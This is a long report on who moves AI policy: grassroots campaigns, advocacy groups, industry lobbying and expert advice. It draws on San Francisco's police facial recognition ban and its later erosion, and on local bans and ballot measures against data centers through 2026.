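# What has moved AI policy: grassroots campaigns, advocacy coalitions, industry lobbying and expert advice compared

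## What counts as moving AI policy

AI policy is the body of laws, regulations and official decisions that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. A city council makes AI policy when it bans its police from using facial recognition software, and so does a county board when it refuses a permit for a data center. State legislatures, the US Congress and the European Union write broader rules. People who work on these decisions disagree about who brings them about. This matters because anyone who wants to pass or stop a law has to choose whether to spend money on organizers, lawyers, lobbyists or research.

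In a grassroots campaign, residents or members organize locally and press officials through meetings, testimony, calls, protests and votes. An advocacy group, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), is a standing non-profit with paid staff that drafts bills, lobbies and sues for a cause. A coalition is a group of separate organizations that act together on one bill, even if they disagree on other issues. Companies and their trade bodies rely mostly on lobbying, which means direct contact with officials to shape a decision. Experts offer testimony, reports or panel work based on their knowledge. These categories overlap. For example, an advocacy group may train the residents who testify, and a company may pay for the research that an expert presents.

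### Five views of who matters most

The argument that residents move policy starts with elections, because local officials need votes and a packed hearing is a credible sign of how people will vote. Organizers against police facial recognition and data centers tend to hold this view, as do members of PauseAI, who campaign in public for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. A report quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* described most AI safety advocacy so far as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

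People who favor advocacy groups point out that residents go home after the vote, while professional staff stay to write the bill, watch the amendments and sue when a company breaks the law. *Shift resources to advocacy now*, a post in a series on AI governance on the online forum LessWrong, is an example of this view. In a variant of it, coalitions deserve the credit. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,914 climate-related bills in the California Assembly. Bills with letters of support from small, rarely political groups passed committee more often, especially when the letter writers were varied. The researchers think legislators take this variety as a sign that a bill will survive later votes. But promising bills may also attract more varied supporters, and statistical controls can only partly rule that out.

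The view that industry decides AI policy often comes from its academic critics, and spending figures support them. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013) report in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* that corporations and trade associations account for over 84% of interest group spending on US federal lobbying, and issue-based membership groups for about 2%. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* that the spread of generative AI has concentrated power further in the largest technology firms. They call these firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because, as NUS's *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* explains, the firms work on every stage of policy at once. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and write of industry interference with government complicity.

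The AI safety field has long assumed that expert advice moves policy, and its members took jobs in laboratories, ministries and think tanks and tried to persuade from within. According to *The invisible side of AI governance*, an essay by a member of the French organization CeSIA, 70% of that group's work goes into private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) read 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government issued between 2016 and 2020. Almost all called for public participation, yet most of the concrete recommendations named industry or government experts. This partly supports the expert view, but it shows only whom officials meant to consult, not whose advice they took.

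A fifth view is that policy change depends mainly on openings and officeholders, and that the four kinds of actor mostly take advantage of them. It comes from the US political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three more or less separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition in society as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work over possible solutions until a few look feasible and acceptable. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who is in office. Occasionally the three meet and a policy window opens, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting chance to join them. A focusing event, such as a scandal, failure or accident that suddenly puts a problem on the agenda, can open a window. Most windows close unused. Officials have little time and many competing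 demands, and as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes, a window may close before any workable solution has enough evidence behind it.

Kingdon's successful advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He compares them to surfers waiting for a big wave, and Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes both descriptions. Some people in AI policy now plan on this basis. Among other approaches, Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends taking officials' interest in AI safety as fixed and designing proposals that reduce AI risks while serving goals the officials already have.

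The usual example of a focusing event in AI policy is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, in the middle of negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Uuk (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that critics had spotted the relevant gap in the draft law in 2021, and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". However, a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, summarized in CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, despite ChatGPT's release. Both can be true, since an event may make a matter urgent without changing how politicians talk about it.

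Much of the disagreement between Kingdon's followers and others is over two separate questions, whether a law passes and what it contains. A policy window may determine whether a law passes, but its content depends on whose text was ready. A group that supplied the text has had real influence even if it did nothing to open the window.

### Six disputes

Holders of all five views keep going back to the same few fights.

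| Dispute | Place and date | What its backers sought | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | US cities, from 2019 | A ban on use by police and other city agencies | San Francisco passed the first ban; Boston, Portland (Oregon) and others followed; a few places later loosened their rules |
| Data centers | US towns and counties, 2020s | Refusal, delay or conditions | Some projects died or shrank; others went ahead |
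| Biometric privacy | Illinois, 2008 | Consent before companies collect fingerprints or face scans | A state law that also lets individuals sue |
| State AI laws | US Congress, 2025 | A ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | The Senate struck it out, 99 to 1 |
| SB 1047 | California, 2024 | Safety duties for developers of the costliest AI models | The legislature passed it; the governor vetoed it |
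| AI Act | European Union, 2021–2024 | Rules graded by the risk of each use | A law with added duties for general-purpose AI models (those usable for many tasks); an amending law followed in 2026 |

In two of these fights, over state AI laws and over SB 1047, the winners only had to block a change. That is usually easier than getting one adopted, but the winners' contribution is especially hard to measure because policy tends to stay the same anyway.

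### Why influence is hard to show

An actor's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if that actor had stayed out. Nobody can observe the second outcome, which is called the counterfactual. Animal Ask, a research group that advises animal-welfare campaigns, described the success rate of a set of bills as the rate at which they would have passed without help plus whatever the lobbying added. The group searched the academic literature for estimates of lobbying's effect and found only one study that isolated it, on one issue in one setting. It advised against using the published figures to predict what a campaign would achieve.

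Where evidence of influence is missing, people make claims of credit that are hard to check. Groups want to impress their members and donors, and officials like to say that nobody swayed them. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reports that in EU trade policy, non-profits complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain that non-profits do. Uuk's author biography credits him with helping to shape the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which may well be right, but a reader can't confirm it from the biography. The influence of private memos is even harder to check. In a discussion of the CeSIA essay, its author conceded that outside pressure may have created the conditions that insiders then used.

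A group's record also depends on which fights it chooses. De Figueiredo and Richter stress that groups are more likely to lobby when they expect to succeed, and that only about a tenth of the interests that could lobby do. Suppose two lobbyists take ten bills each. The first picks bills with a 70% chance of passing and changes nothing, so about seven pass. The second picks bills with a 20% chance and doubles that to 40%, so about four pass. The second has the worse record despite being responsible for about two laws that would not otherwise exist.

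Several actors often want the same thing, too. If residents, an advocacy group and a sympathetic council member all favor a ban and it passes, any one of them may have been decisive, or none of them. A group whose position is already popular will look more influential than it is.

Blocked proposals cause the opposite error, since they leave little trace. A researcher who starts from a list of the European Commission's formal proposals will miss those that lobbyists killed before the Commission took a decision. Groups can also get their way without lobbying. Dür's example is farm policy, where the Commission probably drafts with the farm lobby's reaction already in mind. Researchers know little about how often this happens. To find out, *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) surveys interest-group leaders in eight European polities, including leaders of organizations that hardly lobby at all.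 A company that wanted no law and got a mild one also appears to have lost, but it may have prevented something much worse for it.

### Three methods and their weaknesses

The most common large-scale method, which political scientists call preference attainment, compares what a group asked for with the final text. It needs only public documents, such as consultation responses and the law, and it picks up the effects of lobbying that no outsider witnessed.

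If a group asks for ten provisions and six end up in the law, its raw score is six out of ten. But if four of those six were already in the first draft, the group won at most two changes, and fewer if someone else also pushed for those two. The group may also deserve credit for some or all of the other four if opponents tried to strike them and it kept them in. Establishing that requires finding the hostile amendments and who defeated them. If the group influenced the drafters before they wrote the first draft, the comparison has to start earlier still.

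The result therefore depends on the baseline. The group gained two provisions compared with the first draft, but six compared with having no law at all. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, tested this kind of choice on EU data and found that success scores change when researchers account for the reversion point, the situation that holds if negotiations fail. Counting provisions also gives them all equal weight. A group that wins two demands out of ten may have won the only two it cared about, and may have added some of the other eight to have something to concede.

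*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis, compares submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation with the AI Act as adopted. Demands about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility were more visible in the law than broad ethical or strategic ones. Lake takes this as a sign that lawmaking filters out whatever officials can't turn into an enforceable duty, but he doesn't claim that any submission caused a provision. If he's right, a group can appear influential in such comparisons simply by asking for the sort of thing that statutes contain.

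A second method is to ask participants about their own influence or each other's. This is cheap and covers every channel, from private meetings to street protests, but it measures beliefs about influence. Some lobbyists rate their own success higher than the outcomes support, as Animal Ask notes, while others play down their influence to avoid provoking an opposing campaign. Officials aren't neutral judges either. *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential*, which covers 103 prominent groups and 28 EU proposals, links a group's reputation for influence partly to whether officials regard it as an insider.

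Process tracing, the third method, follows a decision step by step through dated documents and interviews to test which cause fits the sequence. It suits single cases best because the researcher can test rival explanations against the same timeline, but it needs a complete chain of evidence, and there are usually gaps. In Uuk's account of the AI Act, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit where he works, warned in August 2021 that the draft did not address general-purpose AI, and in November the Slovenian government, then chairing the Council of member states, suggested treating it separately. That order is consistent with the institute having influenced the Slovenian officials, but equally consistent with the officials having noticed the omission themselves, and only something like an internal note or a candid interview would show which happened.

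A strict researcher who finds no such note will conclude that there was no influence, which is why Dür thinks process tracing tends to understate it. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure influence. In one case he discusses, a forum of oil companies fiercely opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills and prevented its creation. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Scholars also tend to study the most public conflicts. Most of the disputes above were public while officials were deciding them (the Illinois privacy law passed with little notice and was fought over in court years later), so as a set they're a poor guide to the decisions that companies or experts settle quietly.

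Estimates of influence can depend on how it is measured. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) surveyed 312 organizations and other stakeholders in Swiss energy policy and measured their influence in three ways: how influential each thought itself, how influential the others thought it, and how closely policy matched its stated wishes. The first two measures roughly agreed, but the third gave a different result. Stakeholders with larger political budgets were more influential by their own account and by reputation, yet policy matched their stated wishes less closely.

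Dür advises combining methods, because comparing demands with outcomes tends to overstate influence and process tracing tends to understate it. He admits that this leaves a researcher without an answer when the two disagree.

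## Community organizing: city bans on police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with a database of labeled pictures, such as booking photos, and returns likely matches. Police use it to identify suspects. San Francisco was the first US city to bar its police from using it. By January 2021 more than a dozen cities had done so, according to The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology. These bans are the obvious example for people who think residents move AI policy, because Congress had passed nothing on the subject and much of the pressure came from local groups, some with no paid staff.

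### How San Francisco passed its ban

The San Francisco campaign started years before anyone proposed a ban. *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco*, by the ACLU of Northern California, traces the group's work back to 2009, when it publicized a report that the city's cameras had not reduced crime. The group later exposed a secret memorandum between the FBI and the city's police that removed protections against racial and religious profiling, and it challenged the police's use of license plate readers. Its staff also built relationships with faith groups, homeless advocates, immigrants' rights organizations, the public defender's office and residents.

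Campaigners drew on a police stop from the same year. A plate reader mistook Denise Green's Lexus for a stolen car, and the sergeant who stopped her did not check the plate. According to the federal appeals court in *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014), officers held her at gunpoint, handcuffed her, forced her to her knees and detained her for up to twenty minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* traces the ordinance back to this stop but dates it to 2014, the year of the court's ruling. It took place on March 30, 2009, according to the ACLU's *San Francisco Woman Pulled Out of Car at Gunpoint* (2014). The city eventually paid Green $495,000, according to MIT Technology Review. Facial recognition played no part in the stop, but the case showed what can happen when officers act on a machine's match without checking it.

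San Francisco could use a type of law that other local governments had already developed. Santa Clara County passed a surveillance oversight ordinance in 2016, and the national ACLU published a model bill the same year. Berkeley adopted its own version in 2018. These laws required agencies to explain a surveillance tool in public and get elected officials to vote for it before acquiring it.

In January 2019, Supervisor Aaron Peskin introduced San Francisco's version, the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, which added an outright ban on facial recognition. In April a coalition of 25 privacy, civil rights and justice groups wrote to city officials in support. The board's Rules Committee then approved the bill unanimously. It had five cosponsors by then, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Statement on Unanimous Vote to Advance San Francisco Surveillance Oversight Law*. On May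 14 the full board passed it 8 to 1, with two cosponsors absent. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, cast the only vote against. A second vote a week later made it final.

A short clause in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information obtained from it. A department that receives a match by accident does not break the law if it did not ask for the match and logs it. For other surveillance tools, the ordinance requires the department to report on the tool's purpose, cost and effects on civil rights. A city technology committee then drafts a policy for the tool's use and holds a public hearing, and the board votes.

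Federal agencies, companies and private individuals could still use the technology. (An Illinois law, discussed below, had regulated companies' use of face scans in that state since 2008.) The ban also did not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff could exempt their investigative work by certifying in writing that the law would obstruct it. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors loosened the ban slightly. Its *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) let departments acquire and keep facial recognition technology under certain conditions, so staff could carry phones that unlock by face. The amendment also removed the right to sue over a violation that the city had promptly corrected.

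### How the bans spread

| Place | Date of vote | Result | Whom the ban covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 14, 2019 | 8–1 | City departments |
| Somerville, Massachusetts | June 27, 2019 | Unanimous | City departments |
| Oakland, California | July 16, 2019 | Unanimous | City departments |
| Berkeley, California | October 15, 2019 | Unanimous | City departments |
| Boston | June 24, 2020 | 13–0 | City departments |
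| Portland, Oregon | September 9, 2020 | Unanimous | City departments, and private businesses in places open to the public |
| Minneapolis | February 12, 2021 | Unanimous | City departments, including the police |

Berkeley and San Francisco copied from each other. In a June 2019 proposal, City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019), Councilmember Kate Harrison pointed out that San Francisco had taken its oversight procedure from Berkeley. Berkeley then copied San Francisco's ban, including the clause on information obtained from the technology, but it also scrutinized the text. After ten people spoke at a committee hearing, the members asked for a legal memo on the ban's constitutionality, an analysis of possible loopholes, and background on information received from other agencies, according to the committee's minutes in City of Berkeley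 (2019). Somerville relied less on San Francisco's example. Its bill already had the support of nine of eleven councilors and the mayor when San Francisco voted, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*.

Oakland Privacy is the best example of what unpaid residents contributed. It grew out of a 2013 fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a hub where Oakland and its port planned to pool camera feeds and other surveillance data. Volunteers read the contracts, obtained internal emails and filled council meetings, and in March 2014 the council cut the project back to the port. The city then set up a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission to review surveillance proposals. Its first chair was Brian Hofer, a paralegal who had joined the campaign as a volunteer. When Oakland later considered banning facial recognition, residents who opposed surveillance could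 recommend the ban through the commission.

Oakland Privacy also joined the San Francisco coalition. When the ordinance passed, ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* listed 27 member organizations, ranging from the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America to the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for limits on federal power. Cohen and colleagues linked this kind of variety to bills' success in the California Assembly, though here too, varied groups may have joined because the measure already looked likely to pass.

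### Did residents win them?

The best argument that residents brought about the bans is that they opposed police surveillance for years before any official sponsored a ban. No large company asked for one, and no federal agency recommended one. The same approach then succeeded in several cities with different mayors, police departments and sponsors. Peskin said on Twitter that a grassroots coalition was behind San Francisco's law, which is some evidence, although elected officials have reason to credit voters.

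The organizers also seem to have defended the ordinance successfully. In January 2022 Mayor London Breed proposed a ballot measure that would have given the police large exceptions to it. By the ACLU's account, nearly three dozen organizations signed a letter against the proposal, scores of residents sent messages, others spoke at a board meeting, and Breed withdrew it two months later. The ACLU credits public opposition. However, five supervisors had submitted a rival ballot measure to strengthen the ordinance, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported at the time and described as reinforcing the ban on facial recognition. The rival measure gave Breed a reason to withdraw hers even without the public opposition.

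A skeptic can accept this sequence of events and still argue that paid professionals did the work. Matt Cagle, an ACLU attorney, helped draft the ordinance, and *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reports that one of Peskin's aides also helped write it. The ACLU describes the alliance as "spearheaded by the ACLU", and in 2022 its lawyers and communications staff worked alongside its organizers. A later article by ACLU of Northern California credits the bans to "our grassroots movements", and "our" is accurate because the same organization often did both the organizing and the professional work.

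The locations of the early bans don't show whether local volunteers or professional advocates mattered more. The ACLU has affiliates across the country, but the early bans clustered around San Francisco Bay and Boston, which suggests that a professional group alone was not enough. Both areas had active local groups and sympathetic voters, but they also had ACLU affiliates with staff who specialized in surveillance technology. In Oakland, volunteers seem to have started the campaign without much professional help. The evidence for that is much weaker in San Francisco, where it is hard to see who would have written the bill without the ACLU and Peskin's office.

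Research on errors in facial analysis software gave campaigners one of their main arguments. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The programs classified faces rather than identifying people, so these figures don't measure how often police software names the wrong person. Later that year the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 booking photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up about a fifth of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 95% for police work.

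The most thorough study of racial disparities in facial recognition came too late to influence the first bans. San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley had all voted by December 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, published tests of 189 algorithms. In tests of whether two photos showed the same person, many algorithms gave false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

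Error rates also don't appear in San Francisco's stated reasons. The ordinance finds that the technology will "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's ability to live free of constant government monitoring, but it cites no study. Cagle's public argument, in which he pointed to China, was about tracking and control, which a more accurate system would make worse. So the research probably helped campaigners win attention and allies, especially in the 2020 debates, but it probably wasn't the basis for the San Francisco law.

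**The 2020 protests.** Minneapolis police killed George Floyd on May 25, 2020, and protests against police violence spread nationwide. Within three weeks IBM left the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. Boston passed its ban a month after the killing, and Portland, New Orleans and Minneapolis followed by February 2021. This sequence looks a lot like one of Kingdon's policy windows. A Minneapolis organizer told Vice that nobody could know how her group's proposed surveillance ordinance would have fared without the killing and the protests, but that the case for it "would have been a harder argument to make" to the average middle-aged white resident.

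The protests can't explain the four bans of 2019, which came before them. They may well explain why later bans passed quickly, and perhaps why Minneapolis passed one at all. Even there, organizers had a proposal ready when the public mood changed. Vice also reported polls in which about half of Americans trusted police to use the technology, so public opinion probably wouldn't have produced these laws without organizing.

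Weak opposition seems to me the most serious problem for the organizers' claim. The supervisors did not discuss the ban on the day they passed it, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. They talked about the burden that the rest of the ordinance would put on the police, the transit system and other agencies. *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo from the local technology trade group sf.citi to its members, lists the supervisors' questions, which were about staffing, existing contracts, bus safety and data sharing, not whether police should have facial recognition.

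San Francisco's ban took nothing away from police officers, because the department had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017. The Los Angeles Times described local opposition as minimal. Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, objected to the bureaucracy, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticized the ban. The police suggested amendments and got some of them. Boston was similar. Its police commissioner told the council in 2020 that the technology was unreliable and that his officers didn't use it. Portland was an exception, because Amazon spent about $24,000 on lobbying there, but the council still extended its ban to private businesses.

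It is easy to ban a technology that nobody is using, but somebody still had to propose the ban. Without the coalition, the supervisors would probably have passed an ordinary oversight law or nothing. The organizers therefore mainly influenced what was on the agenda. These votes are much weaker evidence about whether residents can beat a determined police department, which they faced next.

### Who undid the bans

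New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, after a campaign by a local coalition called Eye on Surveillance. The ban's main sponsor on the council, Jason Williams, left a few weeks later to become district attorney. Violent crime rose, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police asked for the technology back. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let officers use it to investigate violent crime. That spring, the trade publication Biometric Update had listed other governments that were turning against tight limits.

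A Virginia law that took effect in July 2021 barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorized it. Delegate Lashrecse Aird had proposed it after a newspaper reported that detectives in Norfolk had been using Clearview AI, an app that searches billions of photos taken from the web. A year later, a new law replaced it and allowed police to use the software for a list of purposes, provided that the algorithm had scored at least 98% accuracy in federal tests. Legislators could then say that the software's errors had been fixed, which would answer a campaign based on error rates but not one that objects to tracking people.

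Several of the changes in San Francisco came from Peskin, the ordinance's own author. In September 2022 the board voted 7 to 4 to let police watch live video from private cameras. Semafor's *San Francisco arrives on the “late freight” to surveillance tech* notes that Peskin sponsored the bill, which Breed's office had written. Opponents had sent the board more than 800 letters, and an ACLU-commissioned poll found that 60% of residents opposed live access. They lost the vote but won a 15-month limit on the program and an independent audit.

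In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the rules by passing Proposition E, a ballot measure from Breed, with 54.09% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. Its backers had raised more than $1.4 million, and Mission Local (2024) names technology executive Chris Larsen as a major donor. The measure lets police fly drones during vehicle chases and install public cameras with the police chief's approval. Before the vote, the San Francisco Public Press explained that the drones and cameras could include facial recognition. The measure also lets police try out new surveillance tools for a year before they submit a policy to the board.

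The ban remains in the city code, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024), a Peskin bill that passed 10 to 0 in December, still refers to it. But the ban is part of Chapter 19B, and the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance* exempts chief-approved cameras from that chapter's requirements. The department could argue that the ban does not cover those cameras.

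Proposition E also covered police chases and the powers of the Police Commission, which drew most of the attention, so nobody can tell how many of its 120,529 supporters wanted face-scanning cameras. The result still shows how vulnerable a local ban is. Eight supervisors voted for the ordinance in 2019, but five years later its defenders could not persuade a majority of the voters who turned out.

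### How police got around them

Police could often get around a ban that was still in force. The Washington Post found that officers in San Francisco asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them, and officers in Austin, Texas, did so 13 times, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. San Francisco's ordinance plainly forbids this because it covers information obtained from the technology as well as the technology itself. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

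In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief interpreted his city's ban as allowing police to use facial recognition results from elsewhere. Chad Marlow of the ACLU told The Markup that the law has no such exception, because it bars officers from spending any time on facial recognition. In New Orleans, a private organization ran a camera network with facial recognition. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that officers who downloaded the organization's app got an alert with a location whenever the cameras detected someone on a wanted list. The police suspended the alerts shortly before The Washington Post published its story about them. Supporters say the network contributed to a sharp drop in crime, while the city's chief public defender objects that the legal safeguards on police don't apply to a private group.

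It is hard to find out whether police are following these bans. Suspects often learn much later, or never, that police used the software on them, and residents can't monitor phone calls between police departments. The public learned only through an EFF records request that San Francisco police had watched the 2020 protests through hundreds of private cameras without the board's approval. The ACLU argues that the ban at least stopped police from scanning protesters' faces. That may be true, but nobody has shown that the department would have done so without the ban.

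San Francisco did little to enforce its own law. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the Controller's Office, found that 31 tools from before 2019, 22 of them belonging to the police, still had no approved policy, although the original deadline was December 2019. Nobody had the job of monitoring compliance, and the technology committee had assigned one full-time employee to administer the law, with no extra funding. San Jose, which matches the level of review to the risk of each use, had four full-time employees and one part-time. San Francisco's district attorney and sheriff had together exempted 48 tools, and the audit lists facial recognition software among the examples for both offices.

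### Where the bans stand in 2026

San Francisco has continued to trim the ordinance. Amendments in December 2024 replaced annual reports on each tool with a combined report every two years. In October 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed further changes. *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), published by the local news site 48 Hills, opposed them. In July 2026 the board voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page revision of the city's codes that also altered reporting on surveillance, according to Mission Local (2026). City attorneys had used AI to find redundant passages, working with a Stanford lab. Board president Rafael Mandelman, who had voted for the ban in 2019, sponsored the revision. Matthew Guariglia of EFF told Xpress Magazine, a student publication, that San Francisco, once a pioneer, had become "one of the most surveilled cities in the country".

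Residents are still winning some of these fights, though the more recent ones are mostly about license plate readers. KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that the city kept its plate cameras in September but tightened the rules for them. San Diego's council voted in November to remove its plate readers and camera-equipped streetlights after several members changed their minds. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, link the decision to growing concern about privacy and police abuse. San Diego already had these systems, unlike San Francisco with facial recognition in 2019.

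In 2025, Milwaukee's police department considered giving a company 2.5 million booking photos in return for free facial recognition software licenses, and residents packed public meetings to object. The department has since banned the technology. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) found in September that cases built on the department's past use of it were still moving through the courts. The ban is a police policy, not an ordinance, so a future chief could lift it without a council vote.

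## Community organizing: local campaigns against data centers

Data centers are a harder test of what residents can do than San Francisco's ban, because some of the world's richest companies want to build them, while the city's supervisors banned a technology that their police had already stopped testing. A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services. The newest ones mainly serve AI, and they need much more land, electricity and water than those of the 2000s and 2010s.

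Campaigns against data centers have spread well beyond the few coastal areas that passed the first facial recognition bans. In *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, Chang (2026) reports that the bans and moratoriums adopted since 2023 cluster in the Midwest and the South, and that most were adopted in 2026. A moratorium is a temporary halt, usually on new permits or applications.

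### What residents object to

Many residents worry about their power bills. A large data center may need new power lines and substations, and a utility can spread the cost over the bills of all its customers, including people who live nowhere near the site. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, told local media (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Voters also complain about water use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the amount of land the sites take up (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Supporters point to jobs, investment and property tax revenue, although finished data centers often employ few people. Some developers ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and this secrecy makes the anger worse. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) cites interviews in which US residents say they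 were surprised by how quickly their area changed.

Opinion seems to have turned against data centers quickly. In a 2025 industry survey, 45% of respondents expected a data center to have a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one. A poll by the news site Heatmap that year found that 44% of Americans would welcome one nearby. In March 2026, Gallup found that 7 in 10 opposed an AI data center in their area, and in NBC's exit poll that November, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. The size of the shift is uncertain because the questions differed, and people who think a data center would help their town may still not want to live near it.

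### How residents stop or delay a project

A data center developer often needs a rezoning or a permit, which a council or county board can refuse. Residents who turn out in large numbers at a zoning hearing therefore only need officials to reject a request, whereas San Francisco's campaigners needed a new law.

Where more applications are likely, residents often ask for a moratorium. Edmond, Oklahoma, has stopped accepting rezoning and building permit applications for data centers, and on November 9, 2026, the council voted 5 to 0 to extend the moratorium to the end of June 2027. Officials are supposed to use the time to write rules. Groton, Connecticut, first paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends that moratoriums last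 at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part.

A pause is easier to vote for than a ban because officials don't have to make a final decision, but some votes on pauses are still close. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6 to 6 council vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 to 5 (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

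Companies find this kind of politics difficult. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, points out that they would have to lobby hundreds of local governments, each of which may write different rules. Hiring good lobbyists in every county where a company might build is much harder than hiring them for one state capitol.

Residents can also bypass officials by voting on a ballot measure, or remove them from office. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

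### The record in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has an exact count of the cities and counties that have paused data center construction. Chang's figure of more than 300 covers temporary and permanent bans up to June 2026. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) examines nearly 700 local measures that FracTracker Alliance, a group that maps energy and data center projects, had recorded by August. Local governments had adopted 84% of them, or nearly 600, but the measures include zoning updates and other restrictions as well as pauses. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. In California alone, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans between June and October, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

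Organizing grew at the same time. Data Center Watch, a firm that tracks opposition and sells reports on it, counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. A separate count in August found 580 local opposition groups on Facebook with more than 640,000 members, though joining a Facebook group takes little effort.

This is consistent with residents moving policy, but rising power bills and a surge of new projects could have produced both the groups and the restrictions. Some places also acted without a local fight. Boise's mayor proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" three days after the November election, and the council approved it four days later, although the city had no applications for one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes this as a wider trend. Campaigns elsewhere may still have alerted those officials, but not every pause can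 be credited to a campaign in the same town.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Ballotpedia counted 47 such measures for the whole year, 46 of which went against the industry.

The measures varied a lot in strength. In Ohio, Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly what 20,000 homes use. Meta's Piqua project could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, 56 times that limit. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter. A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. Harwood, North Dakota, was the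 only place where voters rejected a measure, which would have required extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

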